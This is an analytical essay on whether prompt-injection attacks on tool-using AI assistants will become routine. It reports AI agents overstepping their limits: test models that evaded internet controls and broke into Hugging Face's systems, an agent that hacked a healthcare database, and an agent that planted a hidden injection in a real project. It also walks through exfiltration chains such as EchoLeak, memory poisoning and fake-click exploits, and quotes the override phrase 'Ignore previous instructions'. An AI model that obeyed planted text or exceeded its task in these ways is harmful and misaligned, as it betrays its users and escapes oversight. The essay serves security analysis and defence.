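# Will attacks on AI assistants become routine as they gain access to more data and tools?

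## AI assistants and the ways they are attacked

An AI assistant is a product built on a language model that answers questions or carries out tasks for a user. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The first versions only produced text. Current ones can also search a mailbox, open web pages, edit files, run code and send messages. An assistant that takes several such steps by itself is called an agent. Each function the assistant can call is a tool. A link that lets it read or change data in another service, such as a mailbox or a code repository, is a connector. Companies now connect agents to email, calendars, customer records and finance systems, according to ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*.

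All this makes assistants worth attacking, since an outsider who can steer one can use whatever its owner has connected to it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warned that a wave of breaches may follow as developers build generative AI into most applications without designing for prompt injection. How plausible that is depends a good deal on how the attacks work, starting with how an assistant handles text.

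### One sequence of text

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. A chat window displays a conversation as separate messages, but the application combines everything into one long text before passing it to the model.

OpenAI's guide to its harmony response format gives the exact layout of the text that the company's gpt-oss models process. The text consists of messages, each of which opens with a special marker and a role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool). In the guide's worked example, the system message holds the date and some settings. The developer message holds a rule (use a friendly tone) and a list of tools, including one that looks up the weather. The user message holds a question about the weather in San Francisco. The model continues the text with a line of reasoning and then a request to call the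 weather tool with the city's name.

So far the model has only written text. The application around it reads the request, runs the function, and adds the result (sunny, 20 degrees) to the end of the text under the tool's label. It then sends the whole text back, and the model continues from there. An agent is mostly this loop run over and over. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, describes the same loop and adds that an application can repeat it as many times as the task requires.

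Anything an assistant fetches enters the same text as its instructions, and labels are supposed to keep the two apart. In the harmony format, a system message outranks a developer message, which outranks the user, and tool results come last. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended rule that text from a tool may inform the model but should never command it. But the model only learned this ranking in training, and no mechanism enforces it. A language model only predicts the next token and has no equivalent of a database field that can hold a customer's name without ever running it as a command. Ye and colleagues found that models tend to go by how a passage sounds rather than by its label.

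### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection is text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the name in September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, after Riley Goodside posted examples in which the model GPT-3 was told to translate a sentence but followed the instructions in the sentence instead. Five months later, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described the indirect form, in which the attacker plants the text in a web page, email or file that someone else's assistant fetches.

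In the direct form, the attacker types instructions into the assistant, and the early results were mostly comic. A recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work, and strangers soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. The indirect form is more serious for people who rely on an assistant, because the person harmed is not the one who wrote the instructions. David C gives the example of a recruiter whose system scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview, without ever using the recruiter's system.

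### An inbox, step by step

In a hypothetical case, Ana runs a small firm and uses an AI assistant connected to her mailbox. It has tools to list, search, read and forward messages. She asks it to summarise her unread mail. One message looks like a supplier's newsletter, but below the last paragraph, in white text on a white background, the sender has added a note telling any AI assistant to find the latest message from the user's lawyer and forward it to a certain address. By the time Ana reads her summary, the assistant has forwarded the lawyer's message.

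1. The email arrives. For this the attacker needs Ana's address and a guess that she uses an assistant. The attacker needs no password and no malware, and Ana does not have to click on anything.
2. Ana asks for the summary. The attacker cannot make her do it and has to wait for some request that leads the assistant to the email. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of an email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, makes the same assumption: the victim uses Copilot at least now and then.
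3. The application fetches the unread messages and adds them to the model's text. The note has to survive the spam filter and any classifier that screens for injected instructions (Copilot had one). It also has to reach the model although Ana cannot see it. Greshake and colleagues found that this works on web pages: instructions invisible to the reader still affected Bing Chat when it read the page.
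4. The model continues the text, either with a summary or with a search for the lawyer's letter. Here the attacker needs the model to take a sentence inside a tool result as an order, and this can easily fail. When Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to email his own assistant and make it leak a secret, about 6,000 attempts got nothing out of it, as Willison records in his running notes, *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*. That assistant ran on a strong model and had explicit rules against obeying emails.
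5. The application runs the search and opens the letter. This works only because the connector reaches further than the task. Ana asked about unread mail, and her assistant could open all of it.
6. The application forwards the letter. The attacker needs a way out, meaning some action that carries data to an outsider, and also needs nobody to stop it. Many products ask the user to confirm before an email goes out, in which case Ana has to wave it through.

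Security specialists call the last step, sending private data to an attacker, exfiltration. Greshake and colleagues sketched the whole chain in 2023, describing personal assistants that read emails containing instructions, access personal data and send emails accordingly. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case almost identical to Ana's, but with tax documents instead of the lawyer's letter.

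OpenAI also demonstrated a similar attack. It had trained a model to search for prompt injections against Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent. The model produced an email containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply. This was a proof of concept by researchers, with no real victim. It did not need steps 5 and 6 in the form they took in Ana's case either, because the agent only had to send a message in the user's name, and nothing private had to leave the mailbox.

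Stolen data can also leave by routes much less obvious than a forwarded email. In the EchoLeak attack, which the firm Aim Security discovered, Copilot's answer to the user contained an image whose web address encoded the private data, so loading the image sent the data to the attacker. In ShadowLeak, a demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research tool with a connected Gmail account, the agent visited an attacker's web address that contained the data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this request came from the research service rather than the user's browser, so an employer's monitoring might never show it. The same paper notes that Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and reported no known use of it against customers.

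### Four ways in

Ana's attacker planted instructions in content. An attacker could reach the same mailbox in three other ways: through a malicious extension, through a bug in the assistant's software, or by stealing the assistant's credentials. These methods require quite different things of the attacker.

Planting instructions is the easiest attack to try. OpenAI lists emails and attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages as places where its browser agent may encounter them, and calls the total attack surface effectively unbounded. An attacker can send the text directly to a target, as in Ana's case, or put it on a public page and use search-engine tricks to get an assistant to fetch it. Greshake and colleagues describe two other variants. In one, the user copies a snippet from the attacker's website and pastes it into a chat without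 noticing the instructions added to it. In the other, a short injection makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere, so a filter has less to catch in the initial text.

A malicious extension or tool has to be installed by someone, but it gives the attacker a much better position. The application has to include a description of each tool in the model's text so that the model can call it when appropriate. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide explains that these descriptions go into the system message, which is the most trusted part of the text. In the ranking above, a tool's results therefore rank lowest, while its description ranks above the user's own request. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), agents that use MCP, a common standard for connecting tools to assistants, cannot tell a malicious server from a legitimate one,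 and instructions hidden in a malicious server's tool descriptions can make an agent hand over sensitive data. Attacks that reach victims through software or extensions they trust and install are called supply-chain attacks, and they are an old problem in software generally.

AI assistants can also have ordinary software bugs, because the model sits inside a conventional program that stores conversations, displays answers, checks permissions and runs tools. Chu mentions ShadowPrompt, a vulnerability in a browser extension for Claude. Attackers often combine such bugs with planted instructions. In Claude's chat product, ordinary code limited the page-fetching tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. This should have stopped the model from sending data out in a made-up address. According to Willison's notes, Ayush Paul found that the tool would also follow links on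 pages it had already fetched. He built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and had Claude spell out a user's name, home city and employer one link at a time. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, fixed the bug by no longer letting the tool follow those links. Bugs of this kind can be properly fixed, but David C doesn't expect the same for prompt injection itself.

Some attacks don't fit these categories well. Johann Rehberger, a researcher who specialises in prompt injection, got Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to unpack an archive and then run innocent-looking code, which loaded a malicious file from the archive. He claims an 80% success rate. Willison first classified this as prompt injection, then agreed with a reader who objected that the model had never followed a malicious instruction.

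Attackers who steal an assistant's credentials can bypass the model altogether. An assistant that reads a mailbox holds a token, a string of characters that the mail service accepts in place of a password. Someone who copies the token can read the mailbox directly, however well the model resists injection. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026. The key was for running public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Stealing the keys to an assistant's connectors would give attackers access to much more.

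### Exploited, misused, or off the task

In the same disclosure, METR specified that it was writing about outsiders who tried to get into its systems, not about AI agents that hack during its tests. METR was right to make this distinction, because news coverage in 2026 has conflated several kinds of incident that have little in common except that they involve an AI system and a break-in.

An assistant is exploited when an outsider makes it act against the people it works for, or uses its access against them. When a criminal has a chatbot write phishing emails or malware, the assistant is being misused rather than exploited, because the criminal is its user. The victim is someone else, who may not have an assistant at all. Chu leaves misuse out of the survey as the subject of a separate literature, but the distinction is hard to maintain even there. The survey cites Anthropic's report of an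 AI-orchestrated espionage campaign as evidence that attackers are exploiting weaknesses in agents. Under the definition used here, spying with AI is misuse unless the spies got in through the victims' own assistants.

Agents that exceed their task are a separate problem, because there is no attacker. The best-known case is from July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models under reduced safeguards, and the models got around the controls that cut them off from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls these actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. OpenAI, quoted in Fortune (2026), said the models acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem"; nobody had planted an instruction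 or stolen a key. ITPro reports a similar case from September, in which an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian national healthcare database while doing research. These incidents are alarming, but they are not evidence that attacks on assistants are becoming more common.

A few cases are hard to classify as either an agent straying from its task or an attack. In late July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran hacking exercises with agents that had open access to the internet. One agent, running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, mistook a real software project for part of its exercise. Among other things, it posted a bug report there containing a hidden prompt injection aimed at other people's coding agents. The institute says the attempts failed and that it knows of no real harm. The Mythos agent had strayed from its task with no human attacker behind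 it. But if a developer's coding agent had obeyed the bug report, the Mythos agent would have been the attacker, and the developer's agent would have been exploited in the same sense that Ana's assistant was.

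## What the forecast claims and what would count as routine

The forecast is about outsiders exploiting assistants, and it rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Each tool or connector added to an assistant raises what an attacker can gain by steering it.
2. Models stay open to planted instructions.
3. Restrictions on what assistants may do will not make up for this.
4. Attackers go where the gain is.

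If all four hold, exploitation becomes routine. Most of the argument was published by spring 2023, when companies had barely begun to connect chatbots to data and tools.

### The four premises

*Prompt injection* (Willison, 2023) gave an early version of the first premise. Willison had harmlessly tricked a translation app into answering in pirate English. But developers were starting to let models run searches, call other services and execute code, and he argued that this turns prompt injection "from a curiosity to a genuinely dangerous vulnerability". One of his examples was a prototype phone assistant that was open to the same attack as Ana's because it could search its owner's email and send replies.

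On the second premise, Greshake and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was hard to imagine a foolproof solution. In Popular Science's *Cybersecurity experts are warning about a new type of AI attack*, Willison said that a filter that catches 99% of unfamiliar attacks is inadequate, because attackers keep trying until they find the other 1%. In August 2025 the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote, in a passage that Willison (2025) reposted, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks."

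Not everyone expects this to last. In September 2025 traders on the forecasting site Manifold were betting on when a leading model with public weights would reliably withstand prompt injection and similar attacks, about as well as Linux or Chrome withstand ordinary ones. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking* had the odds at 22% by the start of 2026, 51% by the start of 2027 and 83% by the start of 2030. Only a handful of people had traded, with play money, so the odds are weak evidence. Still, the second premise depends on how engineering goes over several years.

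Willison gave a reason to doubt the third premise in January 2026, when he predicted that the industry would solve sandboxing within a year. A sandbox is a closed-off environment where a program can run without reaching the rest of the computer. If he is right, an attacker who hijacks a coding agent may find little to steal or break. A sandbox protects Ana much less when attackers hijack her email assistant, because the assistant needs access to her mailbox to be useful.

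The fourth premise has some support. Greshake and colleagues argued that prompt injection takes less skill and money than older attacks on machine-learning systems, and almost no knowledge of the model. Their own attack texts often worked on the first try, and they left the spelling mistakes in to make the point. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are now developing tools for these attacks. But attackers can also send ordinary phishing emails or buy stolen passwords, so they will turn to assistants only if attacking them is more profitable. The argument needs this comparison, but most versions omit it.

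### Predictions and how they have fared

The first warnings had no dates or numbers, so it is hard to say what would have proved any of them wrong. In MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023), Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, expected assistants with internet access to be "pretty much a disaster from a security and privacy perspective". In August 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the danger was growing, and Popular Science added that such attacks were likely to become a major category of security vulnerability.

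Checkable predictions came in 2025, when Matthew Jagielski asked 22 researchers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, for the worst outcome of prompt injection they expected that year. Most of them worked in security and privacy. *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll* (Jagielski, 2025) lists their answers, and many people gave more than one. About a dozen expected an injected coding agent to write malicious code that its user would accept, and about as many expected private data to be stolen. Five thought that prompt injection wouldn't be that bad in 2025, though most of the five also gave one of the other answers.

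The sceptics made more specific predictions. Yiming Zhang guessed that damages would total less than $10 million by the end of the year, because people would not give agents broad enough access. Juliette Pluto predicted that no indirect prompt injection in the wild would make the news in two major publications. Javier Rando expected attackers to find more profitable methods that took less effort, since prompt injection is slow and gives attackers little feedback on what works.

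The deadline for all of these was the end of 2025. That December, Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, worried that nobody would care about prompt injection without a headline-grabbing case that caused real economic harm. He had good reason to cite such a case if he knew of one, so his remark favours the sceptics, but it does not settle Zhang's figure, because a company that loses money this way has little reason to announce it.

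A month later, in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) forecast a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year. The name refers to the space shuttle lost in 1986 and to the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of how organisations that ignore a safety rule and get away with it come to treat ignoring it as normal. Willison noted that many programmers, himself included, let coding agents do almost anything on their computers and relax a little more each time nothing goes wrong. The worst version he described is a worm, a planted instruction that infects a programmer's computer and adds itself to the software packages the programmer can publish. He also admitted that every six months he predicts a headline-grabbing attack, and it never happens.

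Willison recorded the prediction on 6 January 2026, so it has about three months left. On 8 August he still stood by it and wrote that he would dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of the year. The break-in at Hugging Face in July does not fulfil it, because no outsider had hijacked OpenAI's agents. The worm has become more plausible, though. In late July Willison described a demonstration by Håkon Måløy in which hidden instructions in one document made Copilot for Word copy them into the next document it drafted, where they could act again.

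Rehberger's essay on the same theme warns that companies confuse the absence of a successful attack with robust security. That is fair, but a forecaster could use the same argument to dismiss any year with few successful attacks as luck, and so never be proved wrong. This is a good reason to prefer predictions with a date.

Gartner, a research and advisory firm, has published the most numerical forecasts, none of which is due before 2028. In late 2024 it predicted that by 2028, 25% of enterprise breaches would trace back to outsiders or malicious insiders abusing AI agents, according to Intelligent CXO's *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back* (2024). In June 2026 Gartner (2026) kept the percentage and the year but changed the forecast to cover breaches that come through "agent-based attack surfaces" because of poor machine identities and weak policy controls. An employee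 who abuses an agent's legitimate access fits the old wording better than the new, so one forecast could prove right and the other wrong.

The firm's April forecast is easier to check because it has a baseline. Gartner expects 25% of companies' generative AI applications to have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9% in 2025. It expects 15% to have at least one major incident a year by 2029, up from 3%. But Gartner seems to include accidents, such as data that leaks through ordinary use, so these figures could rise without any attacks.

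In March Gartner predicted that half of companies' incident-response work would concern custom-built AI applications by 2028. In August it predicted that over half of successful attacks on AI agents would exploit weak access controls and prompt injection by 2029. Because the August prediction is about a share, it would come true even if there were only three successful attacks worldwide that year, as long as two of them worked this way. Gartner sells advice to the companies it is warning, and its April and June announcements don't explain how it arrived at the figures.

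### Routine on three scales

An attack on an assistant can fail, succeed without hurting anyone, or cause a loss. The forecast could be true for one of these outcomes and false for another, so each needs its own test.

- **Attempts** are routine when unrelated attackers keep placing new attacks where real assistants will meet them, month after month, and people who run assistants plan for them as they plan for spam.
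- **Compromises** are routine when real assistants do what some attacker wants every week, and one more case is no longer news.
- **Harm** is routine when losses recur so often that companies budget or insure against them as a normal cost.

Someone could reasonably set different thresholds, such as every day instead of every week. Cyberattacks in general already pass the third test, in Gartner's view. In June the firm called them a "normalized feature of modern business" that markets and regulators increasingly treat as inevitable.

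The scales don't always rise together. Irarrázaval's assistant received about 6,000 hostile attempts and leaked nothing, so he saw routine attempts but no compromises. A successful worm would do enormous harm even if it were the only attack that year. Willison's Challenger disaster would be an event of this kind. It could happen while attacks are still rare, and attacks could also become routine without such a disaster.

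Forecasters can also seem to disagree when they are predicting different things. In July 2025, a play-money market, Manifold's *Computer-use AI agent gets scammed / falls victim to a phishing attack* (2025), gave an 86% chance that an agent would fall for a scam or phishing attack that year. The market's creator ruled that giving away a login or losing money would count, but clicking a bad link and noticing at once would not. One agent giving up one password was therefore enough for a yes, so the traders and Pluto, whose claim was about the newspapers, could both be right.

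### More frequent and more sophisticated

The forecast also includes a separate claim that attacks will become more sophisticated. A reasonable test of sophistication is whether attackers get past defences that stop simpler attacks.

So far the evidence for frequency is better. Google's researchers found 32% more malicious planted instructions on the public web in February 2026 than in November 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint searched for stock phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions", which a clever attacker would avoid.

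The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) describes a more sophisticated attack that researchers have demonstrated. It gives the model no instructions, so a defence trained to detect hidden instructions has nothing to find. Applications separate pieces of data with punctuation such as brackets and quotation marks. An ordinary program reads these marks by strict rules, but a model interprets them less strictly, so an attacker can write punctuation into a product review or comment that makes the model treat part of the text as a separate item. In one test, a planted review reused the identifier of a real button on the page, and the agent clicked "Buy Now" instead of "Read More". In another, a comment on a code repository appeared to come from the project's maintainer, and coding assistants would run the attacker's command once the developer approved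 it.

The frequency and sophistication of attacks could move in opposite directions. In 2023 a misspelled first draft was good enough. As models learn to ignore crude attacks, people who can't write better ones may give up, leaving fewer but more skilful attacks. Criminal tools of the kind Underhill describes could counter this by letting unskilled people run attacks that someone else designed.

### Cases at the edge

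A résumé with hidden praise meant for a screening tool to read, like the CV in David C's example, counts as an attempt because the applicant is trying to steer an assistant that works for the employer. If the tool then ranks the applicant higher, that counts as a compromise. The harm would be a slightly worse hire, which the employer would probably never notice. Willison said in July that "the kids" now use hidden white text in their job applications. If this is as common as he implies, mild attempts may already be routine, and counting them together with attempted thefts would be misleading.

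Telling AI systems to stay away from a website does not count as an attempt if the text asks for nothing more. The owner could have kept the content offline, so the assistant's user loses nothing they were entitled to. For example, one page that Forcepoint found claims that the copyright owner has "expressly forbidden" AI to answer questions about its content, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Another page tells the assistant to credit a particular consultant and suggest that the user hire him. This only just counts as an attempt, because it changes the advice a user gets for someone else's benefit. A third page, which has a PayPal link, a fixed amount of $5,000 and instructions for completing the payment, is plainly an attempt.

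Researchers' demonstrations don't count on any of the three scales if they stay in the laboratory. The attack with the "Buy Now" button worked on released products but had no reported victims. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke AI agents within ten days that July. These results show that attackers could do the same, but they are little evidence of how often anyone does.

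A few demonstrations have affected real assistants outside the laboratory. In 2023 the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan added a line of white text to his public online biography asking Bing to include the word "cow" in its output. MIT Technology Review reports that an assistant later generated a biography that listed his awards, "but unfortunately none for his work with cows". This was a compromise by the definitions used here, though it harmed nobody. Greshake and colleagues tested on local pages and mock applications so that no stranger's assistant could come across their text.

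A phishing email that also addresses the assistant is harder to classify. Suppose an email contains a fake invoice and a hidden instruction for any assistant to describe the invoice as verified. The email counts as an attempt once a real assistant might read it. If the reader ignores the assistant, believes the email and pays, the harm belongs with ordinary phishing. If the reader pays because the assistant said the invoice was verified, the harm follows from a compromise. The bank records look the same in both cases, so an investigator may not be able to tell which happened, and counts of harm will contain some guesswork however careful the definition.

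### Counting compromises

For planted instructions, the number of compromises is a product of three factors:

compromises = sessions × share of sessions that meet an attack × attack success rate

A session here is one conversation or task. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that people run 1 billion sessions a day, that one session in a million encounters an attack, and that 1% of those attacks succeed. Then 1,000 sessions a day would encounter an attack, and 10 would be compromised. The risk of compromise per session would be one in a million times 1%, or 1 in 100 million.

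| Change to the assumed numbers | Compromises a day | Risk per session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 in 100 million |
| Use triples to 3 billion sessions a day | 30 | 1 in 100 million |
| One session in 100,000 meets an attack | 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| Success rate falls to 0.1% | 1 | 1 in 1 billion |
| All three changes together | 30 | 1 in 100 million |

If use of assistants triples and the risk per session stays the same, the number of compromises also triples. News reports of attacks could therefore multiply for years while each user stays as safe as before. This increase doesn't depend on any of the four premises. Predicting only that there will be more compromises is close to predicting that more people will use assistants. The risk per session is a better test of whether assistants are becoming more dangerous.

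What counts as routine also differs between a company and a single user. Ten compromises a day would be routine for a company that serves all these sessions, but a person who runs ten sessions a day would face about a 1 in 27,000 risk of a compromise per year.

Published figures vary more for the success rate than for any other factor. In a July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Code with its automatic safety check switched on. Rehberger claims an 80% success rate for an attack he designed against the same feature, which would give 800 compromises a day if the other assumptions stayed the same. If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, or four compromises a day. A skilled attacker who adapts to a particular defence may also have a quite different success rate from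 someone who pastes a stock phrase.

The rate must be an average over attacked sessions, not all sessions. Suppose a tenth of all sessions run on weak assistants, where attacks succeed 10% of the time, and attacks on the rest never succeed. The average over all sessions is 1%, which again suggests 10 compromises a day. But if attackers target only the weak assistants, 100 of the day's 1,000 attacks succeed. Repeated attempts against one assistant also raise the chance that at least one succeeds.

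Other routes of attack need separate counts, because an attacker who steals a connector's token never appears in a session, and a single malicious extension can affect every session that loads it.

The forecast is about access, but the formula has no factor for it. Access affects the count indirectly, because an assistant that reads more outside content encounters more attacks, and one that controls more valuable things gives attackers more reason to plant them. Access also affects the loss from each compromise, which the count leaves out. Ten compromises a day with an assumed average loss of $10 would cost $100 a day. If the assistants could move money or publish software, and the average loss were $100,000, the same ten compromises would cost $1 million a day.

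## What more access gives an attacker

Each kind of access gives an attacker something different. If an assistant reads content that outsiders can write, such as incoming email or web pages, an attacker has a way to manipulate it. If it also reads private data, the attacker has something worth stealing. If it can send messages, change records or open web addresses, the attacker can use it to do damage or send the private data out.

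One connector often provides all of this, as Ana's mailbox does. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives another example, the official MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub. An assistant using it could read public bug reports, which any stranger can file. It could also open the user's private code and propose changes where the stranger would see them.

Content from outsiders isn't always easy to recognize. In August 2026 the security firm Tenet described an attack called Ghostjacking, in which the attacker sends a request that a company's firewall blocks and records, and the company's agent later reads the attacker's text in that record. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, 42% of Fortune 500 firms run Cloudflare, whose firewall Tenet used, but that figure doesn't show how many of them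 let an agent read the records.

Ways for data to get out are just as easy to overlook. Microsoft let Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, email its own user without approval. The emails could contain images from outside servers, which gave data the same way out as in EchoLeak, even though the emails themselves went only to the person who owned the data. According to Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, that data could include download links that open the user's files without a login.

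### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Ana's assistant had all three, so an attacker could steal the lawyer's letter with one email.

Taking away any one of these abilities stops this kind of theft. If Ana's assistant never read mail from strangers, the attacker's note would not reach it. If it could open only newsletters, it could not read the lawyer's letter. If it could not send anything out, the letter would stay in the mailbox. Developers can design assistants around this rule, but doing so makes them somewhat less useful.

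But attackers may want something other than data. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes a demonstration on Einstein, Salesforce's assistant for working with customer records. Researchers planted instructions in a customer case and waited for a sales rep to ask about recent cases. Einstein then replaced all the customers' email addresses with addresses at a domain the attacker controlled. The company's later emails to its customers would have gone to the attacker, without Einstein having to send anything out.

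Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* describes another test, in which an agent encrypted every email address in a customer table with the attacker's key. An attack like this leaves the owner unable to use the addresses, even if the attacker never gets a copy.

Even an assistant that can only read and answer can do harm by misleading its user. *CoSnitch* (2026), a report by Varonis, which sells data security, describes a web page that planted an instruction in the memory of Microsoft's Copilot when a user asked Copilot to summarize the page. Copilot keeps this memory between conversations, and changing a password does not clear it. Varonis points out that an attacker could use such an instruction to make Copilot present a known software flaw as safe.

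Users often can't tell whether they have combined all three parts of the trifecta. MCP encourages people to combine tools from different makers, and each tool may look harmless by itself. Even a single product can be hard to assess. In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison calls ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, very powerful and "extraordinarily confusing".

### Counting the routes

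Suppose an assistant can read s sources that outsiders can write to, and can take t kinds of action that would be useful to an attacker. Text from any source might trigger any action, so there are up to

routes = s × t

With two sources (email and web pages) and two actions (sending email and opening a web address), an attacker has 4 possible routes, one for each pairing of a source with an action. Adding shared documents, calendar invites, chat messages and bug reports makes six sources. Adding the ability to edit files, run code and make purchases makes five actions, which raises the number of routes to 30. The total number of sources and actions has nearly tripled, from 4 to 11, while the number of routes has grown more than sevenfold.

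If an assistant has s sources and t actions, a connector that adds one of each creates s + t + 1 new routes. The assistant with 4 routes would gain 5, and the assistant with 30 would gain 12. Each such connector therefore adds more routes than the one before. This is the best argument that exposure grows faster than the list of features.

Fewer routes are usable in practice. The application may not offer every tool in the same session. It may ask the user to approve purchases, or only allow emails to people in the address book. Some pairs are useless to an attacker because, for example, a calendar invite may be too short to hold working instructions for a complicated edit.

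The chances of success on the 30 routes are also correlated. If the model ignores planted instructions, all the routes fail, and if an attacker finds wording that works in an email, similar wording will probably work in a shared document. The overlap between routes also helps defenders, because closing one of the five actions to attackers removes six routes at once.

The formula is an upper bound only if the lists are complete. Few people would have listed Copilot Cowork's images as a way to send data out. If the assistant with five known actions has two more that nobody has noticed, it has 42 routes instead of 30. The formula also leaves out multi-stage attacks, such as an instruction that makes the assistant write a document it will read later. Attackers can also do without planted content, as one of the July 2026 demonstrations did.

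### Demonstrations on real products

Researchers had been stealing data from assistants for two years before EchoLeak. Willison lists 14 cases between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Amazon Q. These cases make it hard to accept *EchoLeak*'s claim that the attack was the first known instance of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from a production system. The attack was unusual mainly in how much it could reach and how little the victim had to do.

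EchoLeak (2025) used Microsoft 365 Copilot's access to an employee's incoming email and to every file and message the employee could open. Copilot could not send email by itself, so it had no obvious way to send data out. The researchers phrased their email like a request to a colleague, so the classifier meant to catch planted instructions missed it. Copilot's filter removed ordinary links from its answers, but not links written in a less common format. Copilot's interface blocked images from unapproved addresses, but one approved address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other pages on request. An attacker could then get data from internal files without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers, so customers did not have to do anything.

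*Pwn the Enterprise* describes a similar attack on ChatGPT users who had connected Google Drive. The attacker needed only the victim's email address. In the demonstration, ChatGPT searched the victim's Drive for API keys, which programs use in place of passwords, and leaked them through an invisible image. The injection no longer works, and the researchers received a bounty of $1,111.

In July 2026 Manifold Security, a company unrelated to the forecasting site, showed how to trigger Claude for Chrome without planting any text. Claude for Chrome is an Anthropic browser extension that works on sites where the user is already logged in. ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks* (2026) had warned in January that the extension acts under the user's identity in services such as Google Drive and Slack.

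After an earlier flaw, Anthropic had restricted outside callers to nine fixed tasks. Three of these read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. A task starts when the user clicks a particular button on Anthropic's site, but the extension never checked whether a person had made the click, so another browser extension could fake it. Constantin reported that any installed extension could do this, but The Hacker News (2026) specified that the other extension needs permission to run scripts on Anthropic's site.

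By default, Claude still asks the user to approve the task. If the user has switched on "Act without asking", the task runs silently. Manifold Security rated the same flaw 7.7 out of 10 for severity in the default mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking" mode. The Hacker News confirmed the fake click in the version then available and found no patch as of 14 July. Its article describes Claude reading the mail but doesn't describe the attacker receiving it, so the attacker would still need a way to collect the results.

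A model that ignored every planted instruction would not have prevented this, because the instructions were Anthropic's own. Nor would it have prevented the main attack on Copilot that Varonis published in August. The victim clicked a link to Microsoft's real Copilot site. The link's address contained the attacker's instructions, and an undocumented setting made Copilot run them at once, as if the user had typed them. The researchers had learned of the setting from Copilot's answers about why such an attack would fail.

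Copilot could search the victim's connected Gmail, Google Drive, calendar and OneDrive. In one test it retrieved an email containing a password in plain text. It could also open web addresses, so an attacker could extract data by having Copilot include it in an address, as in ShadowLeak. Microsoft released a patch on the day Varonis published the attack.

Varonis names Copilot Personal as the affected product, and the United Nations University (UNU) says this attack did not affect the enterprise version. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) instead described the product as Microsoft 365 Copilot for enterprise.

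Varonis had also attacked Copilot with a single click in January. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that the researchers got the user's name, location and details of events from the chat history. In the August attack, Copilot was connected to a mailbox, and the researchers got a password. The two tests were not a controlled experiment, and the researchers may have looked for different things. Still, the tests are good evidence for the premise, because the same firm used a similar trick and got more valuable data from an assistant with more access.

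The security firm Zenity found a comparable flaw in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents. According to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*, the attacker's link worked only if the victim was logged in, had access to Workspace Agents and had already authorised at least one connector, such as Outlook or Slack.

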